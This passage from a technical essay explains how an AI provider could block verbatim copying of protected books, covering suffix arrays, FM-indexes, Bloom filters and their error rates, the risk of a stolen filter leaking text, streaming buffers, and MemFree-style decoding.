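The provider can therefore change the match length without rebuilding the index. It can also set a stricter limit for lyrics than for novels, but a search that reports only the longest match can then miss a shorter one that exceeds the limit for lyrics. Suppose the limit is 12 words for lyrics and 50 for novels, and a listed novel quotes a listed song. The model writes 20 words that match the novel, and the first 15 are from the song. The search reports only the 20-word match with the novel, which is within the limit for novels, so the filter allows the lyrics. Separate indexes for lyrics and novels would prevent this.

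Some of OLMoTrace's rules suit a display for users better than a filter. Its matches stop at a full stop or a line break, so a copied paragraph would appear as several sentences, each of which might fall below the filter's limit. To keep the screen tidy, it shows only about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer, whereas a filter would need to examine all the matches. It also selects matches made up of rare words over matches that are merely long. Selecting them this way raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 49.4% to 52.9%, with GPT-4o as the judge.

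The suffix array also helps identify the source of each match. It gives the match's position in the combined text, and a separate list records where each work begins, so a binary search of that list finds the work. For 100,000 works, the search takes about 17 comparisons and the list is smaller than a megabyte. Staff could then tell a rightsholder or a user which passage of which work caused a block.

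The search identifies the source less reliably when the model has changed some of the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it was far worse than a competing method at ranking the true source first. Each new name broke the match, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many programs.

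### The size of an index for 100,000 books

A blocklist of 100,000 books, each 100,000 tokens (about 74,000 words) long, has 10 billion positions. Since $2^{34}$ is about 17 billion, a search takes at most 34 comparisons.

Every entry in the array is a number that points to a place in the text. Four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion places, so each pointer needs five:

$$10^{10} \times 5 \text{ bytes} = 50 \text{ GB}$$

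The program also needs the text itself, because it reads part of a suffix at every comparison. Infini-gram stores each token in two bytes, which is enough for a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. That adds 20 GB and brings the total to 70 GB, or seven bytes per token. A model with a larger vocabulary would need three bytes per token and 80 GB in all. If the filter compares normalised words instead, it has only about 7.4 billion positions, but the books contain more than 65,536 different words, so each word takes three bytes and the index comes to about 59 GB.

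Many servers have enough memory for an index of this size. Keeping it on a disk would be cheaper, but binary search reads from scattered places in the array and the text, and disks are slow at such reads. Each comparison needs one read to fetch the pointer and another to fetch the text, so a search takes up to 68 reads. The solid-state disks behind OLMoTrace can perform 80,000 reads a second. At that speed the filter could check about 1,200 tokens a second, enough for roughly two dozen conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A read from memory is roughly a thousand times faster, so a busy service should keep the index there.

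OLMoTrace has no such choice, because it covers 4.6 trillion tokens. Its designers divided them into 12 parts and estimated about 40 comparisons per search:

$$40 \times 2 \times 12 = 960 \text{ reads per token}$$

This predicts 5.5 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the test. The measured average was 4.46 seconds, even though it included fetching the source documents. Neighbouring searches probably reuse some data that is still in memory.

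Infini-gram answers a search about five times faster by guessing which parts of the disk it will need next and requesting them early. Some guesses are wrong and waste disk reads, so OLMoTrace, which runs hundreds of searches at once, turns this feature off. A busy filter that kept its index on disk would have the same reason to turn it off.

### Boundaries, shards and changes to the list

To index many books, the program joins them into one long text. Without a boundary, the last words of one novel and the first words of the next would form a passage that appears in neither book. Infini-gram prevents this by putting a special token between documents. Since the model's answer never contains that token, no match can cross from one book into another.

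A very large collection has to be split into parts, called shards, each with its own array, partly because building an array requires so much jumping around in the text that the text needs to fit in memory. The program searches every shard, adds up the counts and keeps the longest match. Splitting increases the total work, because halving a shard saves only one comparison per search. Searching one array of 10 billion positions takes 34 comparisons, while searching two arrays of 5 billion takes 33 each, or 66 in total. The program can search the shards at the same time, so the user may not notice a delay, but the provider's machines still have to do the extra reads.

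To add a book, the program would have to rewrite most of the 50 GB sorted list, because the book's 100,000 suffixes belong at scattered places in it. For novels, the provider can rebuild the index instead. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, divided a text into parts, built an array for each part in parallel and merged the results. On a machine with 96 processor cores, they indexed 4 GB of Wikipedia text in 2.3 minutes and 350 GB of web pages in under 12 hours. At those rates, indexing the 20 GB of books would take between 12 and 41 minutes, so the provider could rebuild the index every night.

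The provider would need to protect news articles sooner than that. Infini-gram can search several indexes and add their counts, so the provider could put the day's articles in a separate small index and merge it into the main one overnight.

The same arithmetic works for removals. The provider makes a small index of the removed works, and the program subtracts its counts from those of the main index. If the provider removes one of two novels that quote the same protected song, the main index counts two occurrences of the lyrics and the index of removed works counts one, leaving one, so the filter still protects the song. Subtraction can miss copied text when the program searches for the longest match, because that match may occur only in a removed work and hide a shorter one in a work that is still listed. Until the next rebuild, it is safer to look up runs of exactly the match length. The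 removed text also stays on the provider's disks until then, which could be a problem if a licence requires prompt deletion.

### Searching training data

The largest suffix arrays of web text come from research on training data. Lee and colleagues used one to find and remove repeated passages. Copies of a passage end up in neighbouring rows of a suffix array, so their program could read the array once and note every pair of neighbours that shared at least 50 tokens. In C4, a collection of web pages, it found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times. Duplicate passages of at least 50 tokens made up 7.18% of the collection's tokens. Models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

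A provider could use the same scan to find quotations from free texts in protected books. If it indexed the books together with a collection of free texts, Collins's quotations from Poe would appear next to the original poem in the suffix array.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) used suffix arrays to check models' output for memorised training data. They could not see the training data of ChatGPT and several other models, so they combined four public collections of mostly web text and searched them for runs of 50 tokens from the models' output. Earlier researchers had searched for model output by hand with Google. A match was strong evidence that the model had memorised the passage, but a memorised passage could go unmatched if it came from a page outside the collections.

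Their method would not suit a live filter because they collected all the output first, then loaded each of 32 shards into memory and ran every search on it before loading the next. The work took three weeks on one machine, and moving data from the disks took more than half of that time.

Infini-gram, about two months later, kept the whole index on disk and answered single queries in milliseconds. Liu and colleagues built it mainly to predict the next word of a text from the longest run of preceding words that also appeared in the index. They also suggested, but did not test, using it to help prevent copyright infringement. A program could steer a model towards different wording when the model was about to write a long run of tokens from the training data, especially if most documents containing that run were copyrighted.

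OLMoTrace brought the method to the public in 2025 by showing matches within seconds of an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, classes it as a tool for finding text that a model may have memorised, and distinguishes it from methods that estimate how much a training document influenced an answer. The distinction hardly matters for a filter, because a filter only compares words.

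### Compressing the index with an FM-index

An index of a whole training set takes up tens of terabytes, so researchers looked for a smaller structure. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed relative of the suffix array called the FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes.

The program makes the Burrows–Wheeler transform from the earlier table by listing the word just before each suffix. For rows 0 to 5, these are "the", "the", "sat", "cat", nothing (because row 4 begins at the start of the text) and "on". Real programs also add an end marker.

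The program then searches for "on the" backwards. Rows 4 and 5 begin with "the". No word comes before row 4, and "on" comes before row 5, so the program can tell that "on the" occurs once without reading the text. To search for a longer passage, it uses the fact that the first "on" in the list belongs to the first row that begins with "on", the second "on" to the second such row, and so on. It can therefore jump to row 2, where the preceding word is "sat", and continue backwards in the same way.

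The program can recover the whole text by following these jumps, so it doesn't need to store the text separately. It also stores only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array. When it needs a missing entry, it steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored one. The list compresses well. The whole index is 44% of the size of the original text, and Xu and colleagues estimate that it could shrink to 26% if they accepted slower searches.

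They describe their index as 7% of the size of a normal suffix array, but they are comparing it with an array that has an entry for every byte of text. An array with one entry per token is much smaller. At 4.5 characters per token, the 100,000 books contain about 45 GB of plain text, so the FM-index would take about 20 GB, making it 3.5 times smaller than the 70 GB token-level suffix array.

Searching with Infini-gram mini is slow, however, because the program takes a step for every character of the passage, and each step can require several reads from a different part of the disk. Showing the source is also slow, because the program rebuilds it one character at a time. Recovering 3,000 characters took 1.9 seconds in the smallest of the large collections and 4.5 seconds in the largest, while Infini-gram can retrieve a document in milliseconds. Infini-gram mini also distinguishes capitals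 from small letters, but this would not affect a provider that normalised the text first.

The sizes and times in the table below come from different machines and different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

| Work | Text searched | Size of index | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 350 GB | 1.5 TB, without the text | Under an hour to find all duplicates |
| Nasr and colleagues | 9 TB | 45 TB, without the text | Three weeks for all building and searching |
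| Infini-gram | 5 trillion tokens | 35 TB, with the text | About 20 milliseconds to count a passage in 1.4 trillion tokens |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | About 32 TB, at 7 bytes per token | 4.46 seconds for an answer of 458 tokens |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 20 TB, with the compressed text | 1.3 to 5.7 seconds to count a passage of 200 characters |

For a library of 100,000 books, an ordinary suffix array is a better choice than an FM-index. It fits in memory, and a filter that has to check every token benefits more from the suffix array's speed than from the 50 GB an FM-index would save. The FM-index makes more sense for occasional searches of an entire training set, such as when staff investigate a complaint.

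### Exact answers and a readable copy

A suffix array never reports a match that isn't there. Even if it flags a sentence that wasn't copied, the same words occur in a listed work, and staff can look them up. A single suffix array also handles matches of any length, while a table of n-grams handles only one length and isn't necessarily smaller. Liu and colleagues estimated in *Infini-gram* that a table of every five-token run in 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 TB. Their suffix array for the same text takes about 10 TB.

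In return, the provider has to set aside 70 GB of memory on every server that holds a copy of the index. It also has to keep the books in a form the program can read quickly, because the array of pointers is useless without the text. Anyone who broke into the server could therefore take all 100,000 novels. Compression doesn't prevent this, since an FM-index can reproduce the text it was built from. Even authorised use can reveal protected material if the tool displays what it finds. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could expose copyrighted and personal text in the training data, because it shows users up to 500 tokens around a match.

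A filter can reveal less by returning only the length of a match and the name of the work. Publishers might still hesitate to hand over clean files of their books, and they would probably want a contract that forbids the provider from using the files for any other purpose, including training. The provider could keep the text and the suffix array on a few well-guarded machines and put a Bloom filter, which is much smaller and contains no readable text, on the servers that run the model. Only passages that the Bloom filter flagged would then need an exact search.

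## Testing for a match with a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter records a set of items without storing the items themselves. A program can test one item at a time, and the result is either "possibly in the set" or "certainly not in the set". Burton Bloom introduced the structure in 1970 with the example of a hyphenation program. *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) explains that simple rules hyphenate about nine words in ten, and the program has to look up the rest in a table. A small filter can identify the words that need a lookup, and an occasional error only causes an unnecessary one. In an output filter, the items are n-grams from protected texts, and an error can block an innocent sentence, so the provider needs to know how often errors will happen.

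### A filter with 16 bits

The filter consists of an array of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. Each hash function maps a piece of text to a position in the array, always the same position for the same text.

Suppose the array has 16 bits, numbered 0 to 15, and the provider enters three-word runs from *The Green Ledger* using two simple hash functions. The first counts the letters in the run. The second adds up the alphabet positions of the three initials, with a as 1 and z as 26. Each then divides its total by 16 and keeps the remainder. "The lighthouse keeper" has 19 letters, so the first function gives 3. Its initials add up to 20 + 12 + 11 = 43, so the second gives 11. To enter the run, the program sets bits 3 and 11 to 1.

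| Run of words | First hash | Second hash | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lighthouse keeper | 3 | 11 | The program enters it |
| lighthouse keeper counted | 7 | 10 | The program enters it |
| keeper counted the | 0 | 2 | The program enters it |
| the cat sat | 9 | 10 | Bit 9 is 0, so "certainly not in the set" |
| she went home | 11 | 2 | Both bits are 1, so "possibly in the set" |

The last two rows show checks on text from a model. For "the cat sat", bit 10 is 1 but bit 9 is 0, so the run was never entered. "She went home" is a false match caused by hash collisions. "The lighthouse keeper" set bit 11 to 1 and "keeper counted the" set bit 2 to 1, and the filter doesn't record which run set each bit.

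A Bloom filter never misses an n-gram that the provider entered. Entering it set all its bits to 1, nothing resets them, and the hash functions find the same positions when the model writes the same words. But this holds only for identical n-grams. If the model writes "the lighthouse keepers", the extra letter moves the first hash to bit 4, which is 0, and the run passes. Real hash functions scatter their results much more, so changing one letter usually changes every position, and a near-verbatim copy is no more likely to produce a hit than an unrelated sentence. *SCOPE* (2025), which compares several ways of reducing copying, describes a Bloom-filter blocklist as effective against verbatim repeats but vulnerable to paraphrases and minor edits.

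### The false-positive rate

Six of the toy filter's 16 bits are 1. If the hash functions scattered their results evenly, an unrelated run would have a $(6/16)^2$, or about 14%, chance of colliding. The same reasoning gives the collision rate for a filter of any size.

Take a filter with $m$ bits, $k$ hash functions and $N$ entries. A single hash leaves a particular bit alone with probability $1 - 1/m$. Entering everything takes $kN$ hashes, so at the end the bit is still 0 with probability

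$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^{kN} \approx e^{-kN/m}$$

The share of bits that are 1 is therefore about $1 - e^{-kN/m}$. An n-gram that nobody entered collides only if all $k$ of its positions hold a 1, which happens with probability

$$p = \left(1 - e^{-kN/m}\right)^k$$

Adding hash functions gives each check more chances to find a 0, but it also fills the array with 1s faster. To find the best number, Broder and Mitzenmacher work with the share of bits that are still 0, here called $q = e^{-kN/m}$. Since $k = -(m/N)\ln q$, the formula for $p$ becomes

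$$\ln p = -\frac{m}{N}\,\ln q\,\ln(1 - q)$$

Swapping $q$ and $1 - q$ changes nothing, and the lowest value of $p$ lies at the midpoint, where $q$ is one half. A filter works best when half its bits are 1, which requires

$$k = \frac{m}{N}\ln 2$$

In practice the provider rounds this to a whole number. At the best setting, $p = (1/2)^k$, the same as the chance of $k$ coins all landing heads. Rearranging gives the memory needed for each entry:

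$$\frac{m}{N} = \frac{\log_2(1/p)}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\log_2(1/p) \text{ bits}$$

The length of the n-gram doesn't appear in the formula, so a run of 50 tokens takes no more space than a run of 10. Broder and Mitzenmacher also show that any structure with error rate $p$ and no misses needs at least about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits per entry. The Bloom filter uses 44% more than this minimum, but they describe the more compact alternatives as more complicated and less flexible.

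The standard formula slightly underestimates $p$. Bose, Guo and colleagues (2004), in *On the False-Positive Rate of Bloom Filters*, point out that it treats the $k$ bits in a check as independent, although finding one bit set to 1 makes it slightly more likely that the array is fuller than average. With one entry, two bits and two hash functions, the formula gives 9/16, but the true rate is 5/8. They show that the difference becomes negligible in large filters with few hash functions. An output filter has billions of bits, so its designer can use the standard formula.

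### Memory and speed for 100,000 books

The library of 100,000 books from the previous section has 10 billion tokens and so almost 10 billion n-grams. A collision rate of 0.001 needs 14.4 bits per entry and 10 hash functions:

$$10^{10} \times 14.4 \div 8 \approx 18 \text{ GB}$$

At a false-positive rate of 0.000001, the filter uses 20 hash functions and needs 28.8 bits per entry, or 36 GB in total. Every tenfold reduction in the rate adds about 6 GB. The suffix array for the same books takes 70 GB, so even the stricter filter is about half its size. Removing duplicate n-grams would shrink the filter.

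Checks are fast because the program can stop at the first 0. Half the bits are 0, so an n-gram that isn't in the filter takes two memory reads on average, however large the library is. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports 49.8 milliseconds for 10,000 checks on one processor core, or about 5 microseconds each. The paper's experimental filter, MemFree, held 10-grams from the 800-gigabyte Pile at a collision rate of about 1%. It took up 40.5 GB with every 10-gram and 1.6 GB with only the repeated ones.

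The provider has to estimate the number of entries in advance. New entries can always be added to a Bloom filter, but each one turns more bits to 1 and raises the collision rate. If the provider builds the 18 GB filter for 10 billion entries and adds another 10%, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. With twice the planned entries, it reaches 5.7%. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which uses a Bloom filter to remove duplicates from training data, sizes it for an expected 3 billion runs of 13 tokens. If the blocklist is going to grow, the provider needs to leave spare room from the start or schedule a rebuild.

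### Collisions in a 500-token answer

A collision rate of one in a thousand sounds low, but the filter checks every position in an answer. An answer of 500 tokens contains 491 runs of 10, and the chance that at least one collides is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{491} \approx 0.39$$

If the software blocked an answer after any hit, it would wrongly block 39% of answers that contained no listed text. At a false positive rate of 0.000001, it would wrongly block 0.05% of them. For a service that produces a million such answers a day, the lower rate would reduce the number wrongly blocked from about 390,000 to about 490.

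Collisions also recur, because a phrase always hashes to the same positions. The filter would wrongly flag a colliding phrase for every user until the provider rebuilt the filter with different hash functions. Asking the model to try again would help only if it produced different wording.

Ignoring isolated hits reduces false matches and takes less memory than a bigger filter. Good hash functions send overlapping n-grams to unrelated places, so collisions at neighbouring positions are independent. At a collision rate of 0.001, two particular neighbours both collide with probability 0.000001. The answer has 490 pairs of neighbours, so the chance of two consecutive collisions somewhere in it is about 0.05%. With this rule, the 18 GB filter does as well as the 36 GB filter does when single hits count. Requiring three hits in a row lowers the chance to about 0.00005%.

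Each additional consecutive hit required for a match makes the shortest copy that the filter can catch one token longer. Two consecutive 10-grams span 11 tokens, and three span 12. A provider that wants to catch copies of 10 tokens can store 9-grams in the filter and require two hits. Requiring several hits does not remove matches on common phrases that occur in the protected books, since a long stock phrase also produces several hits in a row.

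Consecutive hits may also come from different documents. Suppose the filter holds three-word runs from two novels, one containing "beside the old stone" and the other "the old stone bridge". If the model writes "beside the old stone bridge", all three of its runs are in the filter, although neither novel contains the five-word phrase. This happens less often with longer n-grams. Neighbouring 10-grams, for example, overlap by nine tokens, so both documents would have to contain the same nine-token run.

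In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe BloomScrub, a system that stores every 25-character run of the protected text in a Bloom filter and merges consecutive hits into one quotation. If $c$ runs in a row are in the filter, the merged quotation is $25 + c - 1$ characters long. This finds the full length of every copy of at least 25 characters. It can also find "stitched quotes", where the model has joined overlapping short quotations, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues count as a copyright risk as well. However, a program can't tell from a chain of hits which work was copied.

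### Data Portraits and non-overlapping blocks

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, made the filter much smaller. They wanted developers to publish a record of their training data that anyone could use to test whether the data contained a given text. Entering every run from hundreds of gigabytes of text would have taken a lot of memory, so they split the text into non-overlapping blocks of width $w$ and entered only those. To check a text, the program still looks up the run starting at every position in it.

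With a width of four words, the opening of *The Green Ledger* gives four blocks: "the lighthouse keeper counted", "the gulls each morning", "and wrote the number", and "in a green ledger". The ordinary method would enter 13 runs. If the model copies "keeper counted the gulls each morning", the program finds the second block. But if it copies "lighthouse keeper counted the gulls each", also six words, the filter misses it because the copy contains no complete block. One more copied word at either end would complete one.

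Any copied run of at least $2w - 1$ words contains a whole block wherever it starts, so with blocks of four words the filter is certain to catch a copy of seven. For a shorter run of length $L$, at least as long as a block, the chance depends on how the run lines up with the blocks. If every alignment is equally likely, the program finds it with probability

$$\frac{L - w + 1}{w}$$

Marone and Van Durme used blocks of 50 characters, so their method has a 2% chance of catching a copied run of 50 characters and a 52% chance of catching a run of 75. It always catches a run of 99 characters, which is about 22 tokens.

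Their filter for the Pile has a collision rate of 0.001 and takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text. They give filter sizes of 18 GB for a rate of 0.01 and 36 GB for 0.0001, consistent with the formula. Building the 27 GB filter took around 12 hours on a machine with 40 processor cores and 140 GB of memory.

The collision test used paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, nearly three years after the Pile was compiled. About 7 runs in 10,000 collided, fewer than the intended 10, and no two hits formed a chain. Some hits were real matches, because the articles contained names that also occur in the Pile, such as "National Counterintelligence and Security Center", and one long name can fill a 50-character block.

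A provider could use the same method for the 100,000 books. To catch every copy of 10 tokens, it would need blocks of five, since $2 \times 5 - 1 = 9$. The filter would hold 2 billion entries and take up 3.6 GB at a false-positive rate of 0.001, a fifth of the size of the ordinary one. But a copy of 10 tokens may contain only one whole block, so the software would have to act on a single five-token match, and ordinary sentences contain many of these. Five tokens are about 22 characters. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character runs, 7.5% of 25-character runs and 1.6% of 50-character runs also occurred elsewhere in it. The method is better suited to long match lengths, or to a filter backed by an exact search.

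Joining hits is also less reliable with separate blocks. The program chains two hits if they are exactly one block apart, but neighbouring blocks share no words, so the hits don't show that one block follows the other in the novel. If the model wrote "in a green ledger the gulls each morning", the program would find two blocks side by side and infer an eight-word passage that the novel doesn't contain. Marone and Van Durme think this is very unlikely to happen by accident with wide blocks, though someone who knew where the blocks began could do it on purpose.

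### Adding and deleting entries

A new article is easy to add. An article of 1,000 tokens has 991 runs of 10 tokens, so with 10 hash functions the program sets at most 9,910 bits to 1. It doesn't have to sort anything or move existing entries, as it would with a suffix array.

Deleting an entry is harder because entries can share bits. Suppose the provider adds "the gulls each", which hashes to bits 12 and 0, to the toy filter. Bit 0 is already 1 because of "keeper counted the". If the provider later deletes "the gulls each" by changing both bits back to 0, a lookup for "keeper counted the" will wrongly show that it is not in the set, so the filter no longer guarantees against misses.

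A counting Bloom filter replaces each bit with a small counter. The program adds 1 to each of an entry's counters when it inserts the entry and subtracts 1 when it deletes the entry, so a shared counter returns to 0 only after every entry that uses it has been deleted. According to Broder and Mitzenmacher, four bits per counter are usually enough. A four-bit counter can't go above 15, and they calculate that the chance of any counter reaching 16 is at most $1.37 \times 10^{-15}$ times the number of counters. For the 18 GB filter, this is about 0.02%.

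The four-bit counters would make that filter four times as large, or 72 GB, slightly more than the suffix array. The calculation also assumes that the program enters each n-gram only once. If 20 listed novels quoted the same song and the program entered the lyrics each time, the counters for those n-grams would overflow. To prevent this, the program would have to enter each distinct n-gram only once and check the master file to see when the last work containing it had left the list.

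The provider could also handle deletions with a cuckoo filter, which stores a short fingerprint of each entry in a table and can remove it again. Or it could put deleted n-grams in a second Bloom filter that overrides the first, but a collision in the second filter would let protected text through. It could also keep a separate filter for each large publisher, all with the same size and hash functions, and merge them by putting a 1 wherever any of them has one. To remove a publisher, it would leave that publisher's filter out of the next merge. Each filter has to be as big as the merged one, so this is practical for five publishers but not for 5,000. For most blocklists, rebuilding the filter every night along with the suffix array is probably simplest.

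### What a filter reveals about its contents

A stolen Bloom filter contains no readable text, but a thief who also had the hash functions could use it to test guesses. Suppose the filter holds every 10-gram of a novel and the thief knows nine consecutive tokens, perhaps from a review. The thief tries each possible next token, keeps the one that produces a hit, moves forward one token and repeats until the end of the book.

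Collisions hinder this attack, so a more accurate filter makes the protected text easier to recover. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a collision rate of 0.001, each step produces about 66 wrong tokens as well as the right one, and each wrong token leads to about 66 more. At a rate of 0.000001, a step produces a wrong token only about once in 15 tries, so wrong sequences soon end. Even the higher rate gives little protection, because the thief could have a language model suggest the 100 most likely next tokens and test only those, which would produce a wrong token only about once in ten steps. If none of those matched, the thief could test more tokens.

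Marone and Van Durme's blocks make this much harder, because finding the next entry means guessing a whole block at once, and ten tokens from that vocabulary allow about $10^{48}$ combinations. A language model could shorten the search, especially for a book it had memorised. With either method, anyone who already owns a book can check whether it is on the list.

Researchers in other fields have recovered data from Bloom filters. *Automated Cryptanalysis of Bloom Filter Encryptions of Health Records* (2014) describes reconstructing people's names and locations from encoded records using public lists of names and places. The procedure took about 402 minutes on a notebook computer, but it relied on a particular way of computing the hashes. *Sampling and Reconstruction Using Bloom Filters* (2017) presents a method of recovering a filter's contents and compares it with testing every candidate.

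A provider can reduce the risk by mixing a secret key into the hash functions, so that a thief who has only the array can't test text against it. But the server that checks the output needs the key, so someone who took control of that server would probably get both the key and the array. A key also protects against attackers who choose inputs carefully, for example to cause more false positives. Filic, Paterson and colleagues (2022) study such attackers in *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures*. Someone who submitted works for the blocklist could write text that set as many bits as possible to 1, but only if they could predict the hashes.

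Keyed hashing still has limits. In *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, Tirmazi (2025) proves that a standard Bloom filter with keyed hashing fails a demanding test in all practical cases. In this test, the attacker chooses the entries, makes a series of checks, and then may either bet that a new item will collide or decline to bet. Tirmazi also designs filters that hide their contents by adding randomness. These suit a blocklist poorly, because randomly turning a 1 into a 0 causes misses and turning a 0 into a 1 causes collisions.

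### Screening first and confirming afterwards

When the Bloom filter on a server running the model produces a hit, the server sends the surrounding text to the guarded machine that holds the suffix array. That machine searches for the passage and returns the length of the longest match and the name of the work. If it finds no match, the hit was a collision, and the text can go to the user.

At a collision rate of 0.001, a 500-token answer with no listed text produces 0.49 hits on average, so the suffix array handles about one search for every two answers instead of 491 per answer. This saving makes it reasonable to keep the suffix array on a disk. The disk in the earlier example can complete about 1,200 searches a second, which is enough for two or three answers a second without the Bloom filter and about 2,400 with it. Real matches with common phrases would lower the 2,400 figure.

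Because the suffix array search rejects every false match from the Bloom filter, the provider can choose the filter's size by how many wasted searches it can tolerate. A false positive rate of 0.01 needs only 12 GB and leads to about five wasted searches per answer. Without the suffix array, the same rate would block more than 99% of answers of this length that contain no protected text.

The second stage also rules out chains of hits that come from different documents. It could use a search like the one in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, which starts with a run of five words at each position in a song or book and adds one word at a time for as long as the exact text occurs somewhere in the collection. Such a search would find no match for "beside the old stone bridge", because neither novel contains all five words in a row.

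Deletion is also simpler. If the provider removes a book from the suffix array, its old entries in the Bloom filter only cause unnecessary searches until the next rebuild. To protect a new book, the provider must add it to both structures, because a passage missing from either one can get through.

*StarCoder* (2023), which introduced a language model for writing code, describes a two-stage check that is in use. The model's developers built a 26 GB Bloom filter from the training data with Marone and Van Durme's method. A VSCode extension uses the filter as a quick first check, and programmers can then look up a match in a full search index to find its source. Marone and Van Durme report that the service runs on one cloud machine with 32 GB of memory and answers most queries in tens of milliseconds. Here the programmer decides whether to run the second search, while an output filter would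 have to run it automatically.

Checking a Bloom filter first is worthwhile because searching the full index is slow. In a test of whether documents came from the Pile, Marone and Van Durme's Bloom filter took 0.015 seconds per document and a conventional full-text search took 11.28 seconds. Both classified every document correctly. The search engine wasn't built for exact phrases, so a suffix array would have been faster.

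| | Bloom filter | Suffix array |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a check | "Possibly in the set" or "certainly not in the set" | Every place where the passage occurs |
| Memory for 10 billion tokens | 18 GB at a collision rate of 0.001, 36 GB at 0.000001 | 70 GB, including the text |
| Match length | Fixed when the provider builds it | Any length |
| Reads to check an unlisted n-gram | About 2 on average | Up to 68 |
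| Hits on text that isn't listed | Yes, from hash collisions | None |
| Misses of identical text | None if the provider enters every n-gram | None |
| Source of a match | Unknown | Work and position |
| Adding a work | Immediate | A small extra index, then a rebuild |
| Removing a work | A rebuild, or counters at four times the size | An index of removed works, then a rebuild |
| Readable text | None, though a thief can test guesses | The full text of every book |

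The provider also has to decide what the software should do when the machine with the suffix array is slow or out of service. The software could treat every hit as a copy, but at a false positive rate of 0.001 this would block 39% of innocent answers. Letting every hit through would remove the protection. A sensible compromise would be to block an answer only after two consecutive hits during an outage. Collisions in the 18 GB filter would then wrongly block about one innocent answer in 2,000, and the filter would still catch exact copies of 11 tokens or more.

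## Checking text as it is generated and acting on a match

A provider with an index must decide when to check the model's text and how to respond to a match. The simplest method is to check the finished answer before the user sees any of it, so the provider can still respond to a match in any way. But at 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to generate, and most people would rather start reading at once.

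Many assistants therefore stream their answers, showing text while the model is still writing. The software can check a streamed answer in small pieces before showing each one, or check each token before adding it to the answer.

### What the user has already seen

With a match length of 50 tokens, the software can't identify a copy until its fiftieth token arrives. Even if it checks every token before showing it, the user has already seen the first 49, or about 36 words, more than twice the length of the opening sentence of *The Green Ledger*. If the software sends text in pieces of ten tokens and withholds the piece that completes the match, the user has seen 40 to 49 tokens of the copy. If it shows each piece before checking it, the user sees all 50, plus whatever the model writes during the check.

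A copy can start in one piece of text and end in another, so the software has to keep some earlier text. For a fixed match length, it only needs to keep the last 49 tokens and put them in front of the next piece. A filter that counts words also can't be sure of the last word until the next token arrives. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, gives the example of a piece that ends with "color" when the next piece may begin with an "s". Frost's program, which looks for pairs of phrases from a short list of rules, acts on the text so far without waiting. It made the same decisions as a full rescan in all 101,653 test cases.

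Copying also tends to start early in an answer. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) gave a model excerpts from novels and found that most copied passages began near the start of its continuations. A filter that let the first few sentences through unchecked would therefore miss much of the copying.

### Holding text back

To hide an entire 50-token copy, the software has to hold back the latest 49 tokens. Each time a new token arrives and the latest 50 don't match protected text, the software shows the oldest of them, because it can't be the start of a 50-token copy. The delay is the time the model takes to write 49 tokens, about 2.5 seconds at 20 tokens a second, 1 second at 50 and 0.15 seconds at 320.

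The user waits only at the beginning. After that, text appears as fast as the model generates it, and the software shows the last 49 tokens together when the model finishes. But if the check is slower than the model, text appears at roughly the speed of the check, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out for safety checks on streamed text. A Bloom filter is fast enough, since at 5 microseconds per lookup it could check 200,000 tokens a second.

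The model can keep writing while a slow check runs. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a second language model that takes 36 milliseconds to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. They simulated the delay for answers of 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces at punctuation marks. Pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds. Checking each piece while the model wrote the next added only 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second it added 102.5 milliseconds, because the model wrote each piece slightly faster than the previous one could be checked. A provider could reduce the delay from a slow suffix array search in the same way.

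SentGuard shows each piece as soon as it passes, which would be too early for a filter with a long match length. A 50-token copy would fill about five pieces, and the user would see four of them before the match was complete. The buffer size must therefore depend on the match length, not on where sentences end.

A provider that finds a one-second delay too long could hold text back only when the model seems to be copying. Suppose the software has a Bloom filter of 10-grams. It shows text immediately until the latest ten tokens produce a hit, then holds the tenth token and everything after it while the hits continue. If it gets 41 hits in a row, the run is 50 tokens long and the software acts. If the hits stop sooner, it shows the held text. Most answers would stream without a pause, but the user would see the first nine tokens of a copy, or about seven words.

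### MemFree

MemFree, the experimental filter by Ippolito and colleagues, needs no buffer because it prevents the model from completing a match. With a match length of ten tokens, it works as follows:

1. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one.
2. The software joins this token to the nine before it, forming a 10-gram.
3. It looks up the 10-gram in a Bloom filter.
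4. If the 10-gram is certainly not in the set, the software adds the token to the answer. Otherwise it sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

It doesn't have to check any other 10-gram, because it checked the earlier ones when it added their last tokens. If $F$ is the set of tokens that would complete a listed 10-gram, and $q$ is the model's original probability, each remaining token has the new probability

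$$q'(t) = \frac{q(t)}{1 - \sum_{f \in F} q(f)}$$

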